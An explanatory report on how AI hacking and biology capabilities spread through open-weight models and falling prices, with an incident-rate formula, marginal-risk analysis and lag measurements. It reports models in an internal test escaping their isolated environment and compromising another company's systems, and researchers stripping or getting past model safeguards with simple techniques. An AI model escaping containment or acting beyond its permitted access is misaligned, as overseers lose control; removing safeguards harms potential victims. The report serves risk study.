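# How dangerous AI capabilities spread and how often they are misused

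## From an AI capability to a rate of incidents

Some AI models have abilities that would help someone do serious harm, such as finding flaws in software and writing code that exploits them, or coaching a beginner through laboratory work in biology. At first, only the staff and customers of a few companies can use a model with such an ability. Within months, many more people can, because other developers publish comparable models for anyone to download and because prices fall. This spread is called diffusion. A misuse incident occurs when someone deliberately uses an AI system to cause harm or to try to.

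The number of incidents that follow when an AI capability spreads depends on how many people gain it, how many of them want to use it for harm, and how many of those succeed. There are very few past cases of the worst kinds of harm, so most estimates combine a little data with a lot of assumption. Readers need to know which parts of an estimate are based on data and which are assumed.

### Open and closed models

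An AI model consists mostly of numbers, called parameters or weights, which its developer sets by training the model on data. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run the model. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review with contributions from more than 100 experts, sorts the ways of sharing a model into seven levels. At the first level, nobody outside the company can use the model. At the second, people can use it only through an application such as a chatbot. At the third, customers pay to have their own software send requests to the model over the internet through an application programming interface (API), and the provider can monitor, limit or cut off that use. Some providers also let customers fine-tune a model, which means training it further on their own examples. At all these levels the model is closed, because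 people can use it only through a service that its developer controls.

An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download, run and change. The two most open levels of release add the training data and code. Most models that people call "open source" are only open-weight.

The difference matters for misuse because a company with a closed model can refuse a request or close an account. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, list five properties that distinguish open models: more people can get them, users can customise them more freely, users can run them on their own hardware, developers cannot withdraw them, and developers can hardly monitor their use. Websites that host an open model can delete it, which deters casual users, but copies remain elsewhere. Users can also retrain an open model to stop refusing harmful requests.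 Kapoor and colleagues also warn against assuming that closed models are inherently safe, since people get around their safeguards too.

Anyone who has a model's weights still has to pay to run it. This inference cost, which is separate from the cost of training, is considerable for the largest models. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint work of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, that inference cost concentrates the risk from the largest open-weight models among well-resourced actors. They add that a skilled team can strip the safeguards from a model once and publish the result for ordinary users to download. Those users don't have to modify the model themselves, but they still have to pay to run it.

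The capability lag is the time between a closed model reaching a level of ability and an open-weight model matching it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts this lag at only several months. During that time, a provider can still monitor who uses the ability and how.

### Who might misuse a model

The usual categories of misuser are lone individuals, criminal groups and states. There are a great many individuals, but nearly all lack money, equipment and training. Criminal groups divide the work among their members and repeat whatever makes money. States are few and already employ experts, so a model may only save them time.

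The risk a model adds therefore depends on who uses it. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 series from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, pictures a harmful outcome as a gate at the top of a ladder whose rungs are the attacker's resources, such as expertise, money, materials, staff and contacts. A model can supply some resources, such as information or working code, but not others, such as a laboratory. A novice who gains three resources from a model may still be far from able to cause the harm, while an organisation that lacked only those three now can.

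Other writers sort attackers more finely. Tse and colleagues use four tiers, from ordinary users who don't modify the model to actors with resources like a developer's. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026), a master's project at Tsinghua University, proposes six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time horizon. All six bear on whether an attacker could succeed, but none measures how motivated the attacker is, which is usually the hardest thing to find out.

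### The basic identity

For any one kind of harm, these considerations fit into a single line:

incidents per year = the sum, over groups of people, of (number able × attempt rate × chance of success)

The number able is how many people in a group could carry out the act if they chose to. The attempt rate is the share of them who try it in a given year, and the chance of success is the share of attempts that work. The formula holds for any harm as long as the three terms are defined consistently, which is easy to get wrong. If "able" means "certain to succeed", the first number already includes the chance of success, and multiplying by it again counts the same obstacle twice. A looser definition of "able" adds people who each have a lower chance of success. For crimes such as fraud, where one offender may make thousands of attempts a year, the formula needs another factor for attempts per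 offender. Failed attempts are also misuse incidents, so a count of all attempts leaves out the chance of success.

The result is a rate, which can be a fraction such as 0.1 incidents per year. For rare and terrible events people more often want the probability of at least one in a year. If incidents arrive independently and at a steady rate, that probability is

P = 1 − e^(−rate)

where e is about 2.718. To see why, cut the year into n short slices, each with a chance of rate/n of containing an incident. The chance that every slice passes quietly is (1 − rate/n)^n, and as the slices get shorter this approaches e^(−rate). Whatever remains is the chance of at least one incident. For small rates the two numbers nearly agree: a rate of 0.1 gives 9.5%. A rate of 1 gives 63%, because some years have two or three incidents and others have none. At a rate of 300 the probability is as good as 100%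 and tells nobody anything, which is why work on common crimes reports counts. The formula also misleads where one attack inspires others. Incidents then bunch together, more years go by without any, and the true probability is lower than the formula gives.

As an invented example, suppose 1,000 specialists can carry out some attack. Each year one in 1,000 of them tries, and one attempt in ten succeeds. That makes 1,000 × 0.001 × 0.1 = 0.1 incidents per year. Now suppose a new model enables 9,000 more people to carry out the attack, raising the total from 1,000 to 10,000. The new rate depends on who those 9,000 people are.

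| The 9,000 newcomers | Attempt rate | Chance of success | Incidents per year, all groups | Probability of at least one in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | – | 0.10 | 9.5% |
| Just like the specialists | 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 1.00 | 63% |
| Less motivated and less skilled | 1 in 2,000 | 2% | 0.19 | 17% |
| More motivated but less skilled | 1 in 200 | 2% | 1.00 | 63% |

A tenfold increase in the number of people with the capability leads to ten times as many incidents only if the newcomers resemble the specialists or their differences cancel out. In the third row, the rate less than doubles, and there are reasons to expect a result like that. A newcomer who depends on a model for every step will probably fail more often than someone with years of practice, and Bengio and colleagues note that many users lack both the skill and the incentive to remove a model's safeguards.

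The last row is also possible. People who spend years acquiring a dangerous skill mostly do so for a career, and they have a lot to lose. A larger share of people without the skill may want to kill. The typical American mass shooter, according to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, is a lone man in his mid-thirties with no particular expertise or resources. Anyone who assumes that newcomers are harmless because they are amateurs is assuming a low attempt rate without checking it.

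The example also assumes that the model doesn't change the original specialists' chance of success. If it raised that chance from 10% to 20%, the specialists would add 0.1 incidents per year, more than all the newcomers in the third row.

Inputs like these are uncertain, so an estimator can give each one a credible interval, a range that the estimator believes holds the true value with a stated probability, such as 90%. If the 90% interval for each of the specialists' three numbers runs from a third of the estimate to three times the estimate, multiplying the three lowest values gives 0.004 incidents per year, and multiplying the three highest gives 2.7. That range overstates the uncertainty, because three independent errors seldom all reach the same extreme. A Monte Carlo simulation instead draws each input at random from its range, computes the result, and repeats this thousands of times.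 If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve on a multiplicative scale, 90% of the results fall between about 0.015 and 0.67 incidents per year, which corresponds to a yearly probability of at least one incident between 1.5% and nearly 50%.

The identity counts incidents but does not measure their size. When harm is heavy-tailed, a few very large events account for most of the total, so a forecaster could predict the number of incidents correctly and still be badly wrong about the damage.

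### Base rates and reference classes

A base rate is how often an event happens per year, or per person per year, in a stated population. To estimate one, somebody has to choose a reference class, the set of past events that count as comparable, and the result depends mostly on that choice. For example, four successful attacks in forty years give a base rate of 0.1 per year. If two of the four happened in the last ten years, an estimator who counts only those years gets 0.2. An estimator who also counts failed attempts may get a much higher figure.

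A class of events can have a rate above zero even if none has been observed. At a rate of 0.075 per year, the chance of seeing no events in forty years is e^(−3), or about 5%. Forty years without an event is therefore evidence against rates above 0.075 per year, but it does not rule out lower ones.

Base rates can also be used to estimate the attempt rate, which nobody can observe directly. If there have been 0.1 successful attacks a year, and an estimator believes that 1,000 people were able to attack and that one attempt in ten succeeds, then one in 1,000 of those people must have made an attempt each year. Any error in the other figures carries over into this estimate. If 10,000 people had been able all along, the true attempt rate was one in 10,000, and a forecast that applies the higher rate to people who newly gain the capability will be ten times too high. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use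 AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, combines reference classes with case studies and expert judgement, and gives the results as yearly probabilities.

When even the reference class contains almost no cases, researchers rely on the judgement of specialists in the field or of superforecasters, who are generalists with a measured record of accurate forecasts.

### Uplift and marginal risk

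Uplift is how much using an AI system increases a person's chance of success. In an uplift study, researchers give one group the model and another group a baseline, such as the internet without AI, and compare how well the two groups do at the same task.

An alarming demonstration of an AI capability proves little without a baseline, such as what people can already do with a search engine. In *The PPOu Framework*, Goldstein and Sastry (2024) describe a 2023 exercise in which students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology got a chatbot to name four potential pandemic pathogens. The exercise drew attention from policymakers and the press, but it did not test whether the chatbot was any better than a search engine. Later studies that did make such a comparison had more mixed results. Kapoor and colleagues cite two studies from early 2024 that found no significant gain over the internet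 in access to the relevant information. The models in those studies are long out of date, so the results are weak evidence about today's models, which still need the same kind of comparison.

Marginal risk applies the same thought to society as a whole: it is the risk a model adds beyond what existing tools and information already allow. In its present form the idea comes from Kapoor and colleagues, who were writing in the middle of a quarrel over whether developers should release model weights at all. They borrowed from threat modelling in computer security and set out six steps for any one kind of misuse:

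1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Establish how much of this harm already happens without open models.
3. Establish what defences already exist.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the harm, given steps 2 and 3.
5. Ask how easily society could defend itself against the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions, for instance about how fast inference costs will fall.

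Kapoor and colleagues examined seven earlier studies and found that six did not fully cover these steps. They considered those six insufficient to show an added risk, but did not call them wrong. They then worked through two cases themselves. They judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers had long had tools for the job and defenders could use the new models too. They judged it considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because open models let people without skill make such images of a particular person, many of the models ran on a phone or laptop, and there had already been victims.

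The first of these verdicts is now dated. It rested on three assumptions: that defenders would keep better access to the best tools, that they would invest in using them, and that the balance between attack and defence would not shift dramatically as models improved. In July 2026, according to CSIS, OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal test had escaped their isolated environment through a previously unknown flaw and compromised systems at another company, Hugging Face. Those models were closed, but open models lag closed ones by months, so what closed models can do is a fair guide to what open ones will soon do. Because Kapoor and colleagues stated their assumptions, it is easy to see which part of the argument needs redoing.

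They also note that the method does not weigh a model's benefits against its risks, so it is not enough on its own to decide whether to release the model, and that it does not cover dangers nobody has thought of yet.

Official guidance has since adopted this idea. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a second public draft of voluntary guidelines, applies only to the additional or novel risk that a model brings. The institute was part of NIST, the American standards agency, which announced the draft in *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* and listed the emphasis on marginal risk among the main changes from the July 2024 version. The draft advises developers to consider how many malicious actors may exist, how motivated and capable they are, and what tools they already have. These are nearly the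 same terms as in the basic identity, although the institute does not multiply them together. CSIS recommends making much the same comparison separately for novices, experts, organisations and states. Tse and colleagues would scale the amount of testing to the marginal risk, so that an open-weight model that surpasses the best closed ones gets the most scrutiny and one well below them gets a lighter check.

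Marginal risk is the difference between two incident rates calculated with the identity. In the third row of the table, the new model raises the rate from 0.10 to 0.19, so it adds 0.09 incidents per year. But suppose the model is open-weight, and a closed service had already put the attack within reach of 6,000 of the 9,000 newcomers. Then the open release adds only the other 3,000 newcomers, and 0.03 incidents per year. Both figures are correct, but only the second includes the closed service in its baseline. Zhang observes that comparisons need a shared baseline and that such baselines are often hard to establish. Tse and colleagues complain that most evaluations still do not systematically measure models against one. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) still treats as open the question of how much risk open-weight models add to that from closed ones,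 which Kapoor and colleagues posed two and a half years earlier.

A further objection is that if each developer compares a new model with the one before, every increase in risk can look small. Bengio and colleagues point out that these steps can add up to a substantial increase in total risk. Ten releases that each raise the rate of incidents by 10% leave it 2.6 times as high as at the start, even though no one approved more than a 10% increase at any step. Marginal risk is useful for judging what one release changes, but judging the total danger requires a fixed baseline.

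### Occurring, detected and published incidents

The identity gives the number of incidents that occur, which is larger than the number anyone can count. Companies, investigators and the police detect only some incidents, and only some of those become public through a company's report, a court case, a news story or a database.

Suppose that 1,000 incidents occur in a year, of which 200 are detected and 20 become public. The next year another 1,000 occur, but companies have improved their monitoring and detect 400, of which 40 become public. The published count has doubled, although the amount of misuse has not changed. The published count can also fall without a fall in misuse, if companies become more reluctant to report incidents or journalists lose interest.

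Detection also works differently for open and closed models. Goldstein and Sastry explain that the provider of a closed model can monitor requests and answers directly, while outsiders have to piece together cases involving open-weight models from public traces, criminal forums, leaked chat logs and interviews. Suppose the 1,000 incidents are split evenly between closed and open models, and observers catch 35% of the closed-model cases and 5% of the open ones. They then see 175 closed-model cases and 25 open ones, so it looks as if people misuse closed models seven times as often.

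Goldstein and Sastry draw the general lesson from research on cyberattacks, where analysts face the same problem. If hidden cases differ in kind from those that come to light, the visible cases give a biased picture, and collecting more of them does not correct the bias. It is reasonable to expect such a difference here, since careful attackers are harder to catch than careless ones.

Counts can also be too high. A security researcher and a criminal may both ask a model to look for flaws in a program, and Kapoor and colleagues doubt that a provider can reliably tell them apart, so some detected cases are not misuse. A provider also seldom sees what users do with a model's answers, so its figures are mostly of attempts, many of them blocked. A database drawn from news stories tends to record harm that somebody suffered, so adding or comparing the two sets of figures mixes attempts with actual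 harm.

The U.S. AI Safety Institute's draft, which is voluntary, treats monitoring for misuse and reporting it as separate practices. For reporting, it advises developers to first define which events they will report, then share verified cases in a standard format with incident databases and other developers. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues found that systematic data on how common and severe AI-related harms are remained limited for most risks. Data are even scarcer for open-weight models, because the developer cannot see how people use a model once its weights are released. Tse and colleagues suggest that these developers watch for abuse on comparable closed services and infer from it what people may be doing with the downloaded copies.

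## Open-weight models and the gap in hacking ability

The capability lag determines how long a dangerous ability is limited to models whose providers can monitor its use. For hacking, the most detailed public measurement comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that has tracked the hacking skills of leading models since 2023. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, compares two Chinese open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, with closed models from the American companies Anthropic and OpenAI. The open models trailed by 4 to 7 months. In AISI's internal tests of open models from January to September 2025, the lag was 6 to 10 months.

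### How AISI turned scores into months

AISI used two kinds of test. One was a set of 70 narrow tasks, each requiring a particular skill, such as finding a flaw in a program or solving a problem in cryptography. Eighteen suit someone with a technical background but little knowledge of security, such as a data analyst. Another 25 suit someone with one to three years' experience in security, 19 someone with three to ten years, and 8 someone with more than ten. Every model got five attempts at each task, and AISI compared the average success rates. The full set has 96 tasks, but AISI used only 70 so that it could compare results with those of older models.

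The other test was a cyber range, a simulated network with deliberate flaws for an attacker to find. "The Last Ones" imitates a company network of about 20 machines. A complete attack takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network and has to plan and carry out the rest by itself. Each model made ten runs, and AISI recorded the average number of steps it completed.

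To get a lag from these scores, one looks for the earliest closed model that did as well as the open one and counts the time between the two releases:

lag = release date of the open model − release date of the first closed model to match it

On the narrow tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex at all four levels of difficulty. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, dates both to 5 February 2026. Z.ai published GLM-5.2's weights a little over four months later, on 16 June (Willison, 2026, *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM*). In the simulated network, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which dates from 24 November 2025, almost seven months before GLM-5.2's weights were published.

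The 4 and the 7 therefore come from two different tests, and the range between them is not a margin of error. V4-Pro fits that range less well. It matched Opus 4.5 on the narrow tasks, which gives a lag of five months. In the simulated network, however, it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the best closed models at hacking. By the formula, V4-Pro's lag on that test was at least seven months.

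AISI treats the network test as the weaker evidence about the lag, because AISI has only a few ranges but many narrow tasks. When a model stalls halfway, the step count also doesn't show whether it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or lost track of a long job. The range has no active defenders, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a good result is evidence that a model can attack a badly defended network, but only weak evidence that it can attack a better defended one. These easy conditions matter a great deal for judging the danger. They matter less for measuring the lag, since the open and closed models both faced them, although the lag could be longer on a well-defended network. AISI also made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, so it thinks it slightly underestimated them.

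### Catching up with the jump of April 2026

GLM-5.2 matched closed models from just before April 2026. That month, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability AISI had seen. AISI warned that no one could predict from the July result whether open models would make the same jump.

Later in July, AISI and its U.S. counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), jointly tested Kimi K3, a new model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of "The Last Ones" on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one run out of ten, compared with six and seven for the two best closed models. The institutes also gave the models 41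 real flaws in a component of the Chrome browser to exploit. The best closed models achieved the most severe outcome, which lets an attacker hijack the target, in 20 cases on average, while Kimi K3 achieved it in none.

Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, closed most of that gap. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published in December, reports that it did about as well on three new ranges with stronger defences as Claude Mythos 5, which represented the closed frontier of June 2026. The new ranges address part of the earlier objection because they include real-time antivirus software and patched machines. Kimi K3.1 Pro still got around these defences in some runs, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *UK AISI says open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos 5* (2026). On one range, Kimi K3.1 Pro finished the whole attack in three runs out of ten and Mythos 5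 in two. Neither model finished the hardest range.

With only ten runs, three successes are compatible with a true success rate of about 7% to 65%, and two successes with a rate of about 3% to 56%. These results can't establish which model is better or rule out a sizeable difference in either direction. The comparison is more convincing because the two models had similar results on all three ranges.

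Anthropic released Mythos 5 on 9 June, and Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, so the formula gives a lag of 148 days, or almost five months. That figure is right only if Mythos 5 was the first closed model at that level. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) describes Mythos 5 as only a modest improvement on Mythos Preview in tests of hacking. If Mythos Preview would have done equally well on the new ranges, the lag is about seven months, counted from April. Both figures fall within the range AISI gave in July, and AISI concludes that the gap has broadly held.

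### Lags in general ability

Epoch AI measures the lag in general ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmark tests into one score. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models lagged by an average of three months, and in May 2026 it estimated four months for the period since January. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) instead used the length of the tasks that models can complete, and estimated a lag of 4.4 months.

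Epoch also has a version of the index for hacking. In October 2026 the best open-weight model on it was GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts GLM-5.3's lag at six to seven months. By Epoch's figures, open models are further behind in hacking than in overall ability. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found the opposite. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 was about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6, which was four months older, but its overall ability was closer to that of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was six months older.

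*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used another general index, from the testing company Artificial Analysis. For each open model, it counted the days between when a publicly available closed model first had an equal or higher score and when the open model's weights became public. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out and 93 days behind on 3 December.

| Source | What it measured | Open model | Closed model with a similar score | Lag |
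|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability | Average of the best | – | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | Average of the best | – | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking, narrow tasks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking, simulated network | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
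| CAISI, July 2026 | General ability | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 | 6–7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5.1 | 2 months at release, 3 months on 3 December |
| AISI, December 2026 | Hacking, three new networks | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 | 5 months |

### Why the figures differ

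Some of the disagreement comes from measuring the lag to different end dates. The lag grows every day until the next strong open model is released, then drops. For example, no open model better than Kimi K3.1 Pro appeared between 4 November and 3 December, so the lag grew by 29 days. AISI counts up to the open model's release, while Epoch's estimate of 6 to 7 months counts back from mid-October. Z.ai had published GLM-5.3's weights around the end of August, and counting to that date gives a lag of four to six months, similar to AISI's.

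The choice of tasks matters more. When a test is too easy, all the good models score near the top and the lag almost vanishes. CAISI gave GLM-5.2 and Mythos Preview 30 problems in the style of a school mathematics competition, and they scored 98.6% and 99.5%. On the Chrome flaws, they scored 21.4% and 57.2%. An index with many easy tests therefore makes the gap look smaller than it is on hard ones. The measured lag also depends on whether developers can see the questions. *How far behind are open models?* draws on 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months on those with public questions, but eight to ten months on those with private ones. Developers may have trained on the public questions or on very similar ones.

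Results also depend on elicitation, which is the effort testers put into getting the best out of a model, for instance through better instructions, better tools or a larger budget for each attempt. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5 to 10% lower without instructions that Z.ai had supplied. CAISI switched off the outer safeguards on the American models because refusals would have hidden what the models could do. *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) reports that AISI did the same with Mythos 5 in December but ran Kimi K3.1 Pro as Moonshot offers it. These are sensible ways to compare ability, but the resulting scores overstate how much hacking help an ordinary customer gets from the closed models.

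Raschka points out that companies may have reached a given score earlier with a private model, in which case open-weight models lag further behind the best models that exist than behind the best ones on sale. Mythos Preview falls between private and public, because Anthropic gave it only to selected defenders. Someone measuring how long an ability stayed under a provider's control should start from the first outside access. A forecast of when the abilities now inside the laboratories will become downloadable would ideally start from the earlier, private date, which is seldom known.

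Closed models also improve in jumps, which makes the lag an erratic measure. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give the scores behind the October figure. GLM-5.3 scored 160 on the hacking index. The closed frontier stood at 157 in March, with GPT-5.4, and jumped to 165 in April, with Mythos Preview. GPT-5.5 scored 162 later that month. Mythos Preview was therefore the first closed model to match any score from 158 to 165, so an open developer could gain seven points without shortening the lag. Had GLM-5.3 scored 157, it would have been matched with GPT-5.4, and the lag would have been over a month longer. Some of the scores rest on only a few tests, so a one-point difference could easily be noise. On Epoch's general index, the uncertainty range for Kimi K2.6, an earlier Moonshot model, ran from about 148 to 159 points, wider than the average gap of 8 points between open and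 closed models.

Because these measures are rough, trends in the lag are hard to trust. *How far behind is open-source AI?* reports that the lag fell from nearly ten months in December 2024 to between two and three and a half months by mid-2026, whereas *How far behind are open models?* reports that it was smallest in January 2025. In mid-2026, Dborin, in *Prediction*, extended the trend line of one index and predicted that the lag would reach zero on 3 December 2026, but Raschka measured a lag of 93 days on that date. Dborin's average over 18 benchmarks, which had stayed flat at just under five months, was the better guide. AISI's finding that the lag in hacking shrank between 2025 and July 2026 also calls for some caution, since it compares only a handful of models. Still, every recent figure in the table is between two and seven months, and no reasonable choice of method would produce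 a lag of years.

### Why a steady lag still means rising ability

Suppose open models always trail closed ones by five months. In November, anyone with the hardware can then do what the best closed model could do in June, without a provider's permission. The lag stays the same, but the ability available to everyone rises as fast as it does at the frontier.

AISI's results follow this pattern. In the summer of 2026, GLM-5.2 completed an average of 11 of 32 steps in a network without defences. By December, a downloadable model could sometimes take over a network with antivirus software on its machines, though the lag had hardly changed. In the identity from the previous section, the number of people able to carry out an attack depends on how good the available models are relative to the target's defences, so it can rise steeply while the lag stays at five months.

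The lag measures how much warning defenders get. AISI describes it as a window in which defenders who have the best closed systems can prepare. Anthropic gave selected defenders access to Mythos Preview for this purpose, and *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software with it. About five months after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic judged that GLM-5.3 had similarly strong abilities. Even after a defender has found a vulnerability, attackers can exploit it on any machine until the fix is installed there, so five months of warning helps an organisation that updates its software every week much more than one that updates every other year.

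### What open release changes

Once a model's weights are public, the developer can no longer monitor, filter or ban everyone who uses it. The only safeguard that comes with every copy is the model's trained tendency to refuse harmful requests, and people who have the weights can often remove that easily.

The developer of an open model also loses the chance to correct a mistake. If someone finds a way around a closed model's safeguards, the company can repair them for every user at once, but the developer of an open model can only publish a safer version, which nobody has to switch to. People also keep finding better ways to use a model after its release, so its ability grows from the first day. An error in a pre-release test is therefore more serious for an open model than for a closed one.

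The benefits of open weights come from the same loss of control. AISI notes that users can run the model without sending data to anyone, adapt it to their own work, and build on it knowing that no provider can change or discontinue it. A hospital that wants to check its own software without showing it to an outside company has good reason to prefer an open model. Some AI safety research also needs access to the weights.

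Most recent open models did little to resist misuse even before anyone tampered with them. SaferAI, a nonprofit that evaluates AI risks, gave GLM-5.2 offensive hacking tasks and biology tasks with both peaceful and harmful uses. The model refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so many of the hacking tasks that SaferAI could not complete that part of the test.

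CAISI's results with GLM-5.2 were more mixed. The model refused most of 30 requests that plainly stated a malicious purpose, even when CAISI used well-known tricks for getting round refusals. It never refused when CAISI asked it to develop exploits step by step without giving a malicious reason. The two evaluations are compatible if the model refuses mainly when a request sounds malicious. Such a safeguard would stop people who state their malicious purpose. Stricter refusals, like those of Opus 4.7, also block security testers, whose requests look much like a criminal's.

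### What developers can do before release

Developers cannot fix an open-weight model after releasing it, so the useful precautions come before release. One is to modify the model as a capable attacker might, then test it. OpenAI did this in August 2025 with gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since 2019. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI trained gpt-oss further to make it as capable as it could in biology and hacking, then compared it with other models. The modified gpt-oss still did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had already placed below its threshold for high risk in both fields. In biology, it was at most slightly more capable than existing open models. OpenAI released the weights partly because of these results.

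This test is stricter than those AISI and CAISI ran on the Chinese models. CAISI left GLM-5.2's built-in safeguards in place and did not test modified versions. A worst-case test can still miss what better tools or later discoveries would add, and it covers only the harms the developer thinks of. The conclusion about gpt-oss also dates from 2025. A similar study of a model as strong as Kimi K3.1 Pro would start from a far higher level of ability, and each strong open release makes it easier for the next model to count as "no worse than what is already out there."

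On 14 August 2026, Z.ai warned that GLM-5.3 was very good at finding and exploiting security flaws, and said it would therefore hold back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen the model's safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* adds that vetted security partners took part in the evaluation, and that Z.ai then released the weights under a licence with few restrictions. A month later, Fasano and colleagues, who work for the competitor Anthropic, got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of attempts with simple techniques. The delay was short compared with a lag of five months, and it seems to have given some time to prepare without making the released model much harder to misuse.

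Moonshot tried to make the model itself less capable of hacking. It removed hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data and from the practice environments where the model learned by trial and error, but kept general programming. The company wanted to avoid releasing weights that would extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026). The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that the removal lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, which is still above the 33% its predecessor scored.

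The filtering doubled the share of the test that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but removed only about a sixth of the gain over the previous model. This is probably because much of hacking is programming, and Moonshot had kept the programming material. Moonshot also can't prevent someone with the weights from training the model on the missing material. The effort met Moonshot's own standard, because closed models were still better at hacking when Moonshot released the weights. But that standard compares the model with closed models, whose providers can monitor and ban their users. Kimi K3.1 Pro was a clear advance over the other models that anyone could download, and the first open-weight model that AISI found to be about as capable as Mythos 5.

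## The falling price of a given level of ability

Anyone can download Kimi K3.1 Pro, but running it costs money, as does using a closed model through an API. The price of a given level of ability therefore limits how many people can use it. That price has fallen fast. The steepest published estimates are for 2023 and 2024, and most newer estimates are of a 5- to 10-fold drop each year.

### How to track the price

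Companies charge for AI models by the token, a piece of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word. To track the price of a given level of ability, researchers pick a benchmark score and find the cheapest model at each date that scored at least that well. Token prices alone don't show how the price of ability has changed, because models keep improving.

GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, scored 64.8% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and university subjects. In data from Epoch AI, that level of performance cost $20 per million tokens in November 2022. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo brought it down to $2 in March 2023, and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku to $0.50 a year later. By October 2024 Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B offered it for $0.07. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2025), a chapter of the university's yearly AI Index, describes this as a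 more than 280-fold reduction in about 18 months. The two models actually came out 22 months apart, which makes a difference when converting the decline to a yearly rate:

yearly decline = (first price / last price)^(1 / number of years)

Over 22 months, a 280-fold decline works out at about 22-fold a year. Over 18 months it would be 43-fold.

In 2025 Epoch AI fitted trends to the price of reaching a given score on six benchmarks, using several score levels for most of them. The declines ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold a year. The price of matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year.

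The 900-fold figure is the least reliable. It is for matching GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from May 2024, on the same science questions, and it is based on four models released over seven months. In that time the price fell about 60-fold, from $7.50 to $0.12. It would have fallen 900-fold if the trend had lasted a full year, but Epoch AI doubted that the fastest declines would persist.

### Newer and lower estimates

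Token prices leave out how many tokens a model uses. Many recent models reason at length before they answer, so an answer can be expensive even when each token is cheap. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, therefore worked out what it cost to run a whole benchmark. They multiplied the tokens each model used by the lowest price any provider charged at the time, then fitted an equation of this form:

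log(cost of a run) = a + b × score + c × time

The coefficient c measures how fast the price changes for models with the same score, and the yearly decline is e^(−c). The score is put on a scale that stretches out near 0% and 100%, where each extra point is harder to gain. The main analysis leaves out any model that an earlier one had beaten on both price and score, since a buyer looking for value would not choose it.

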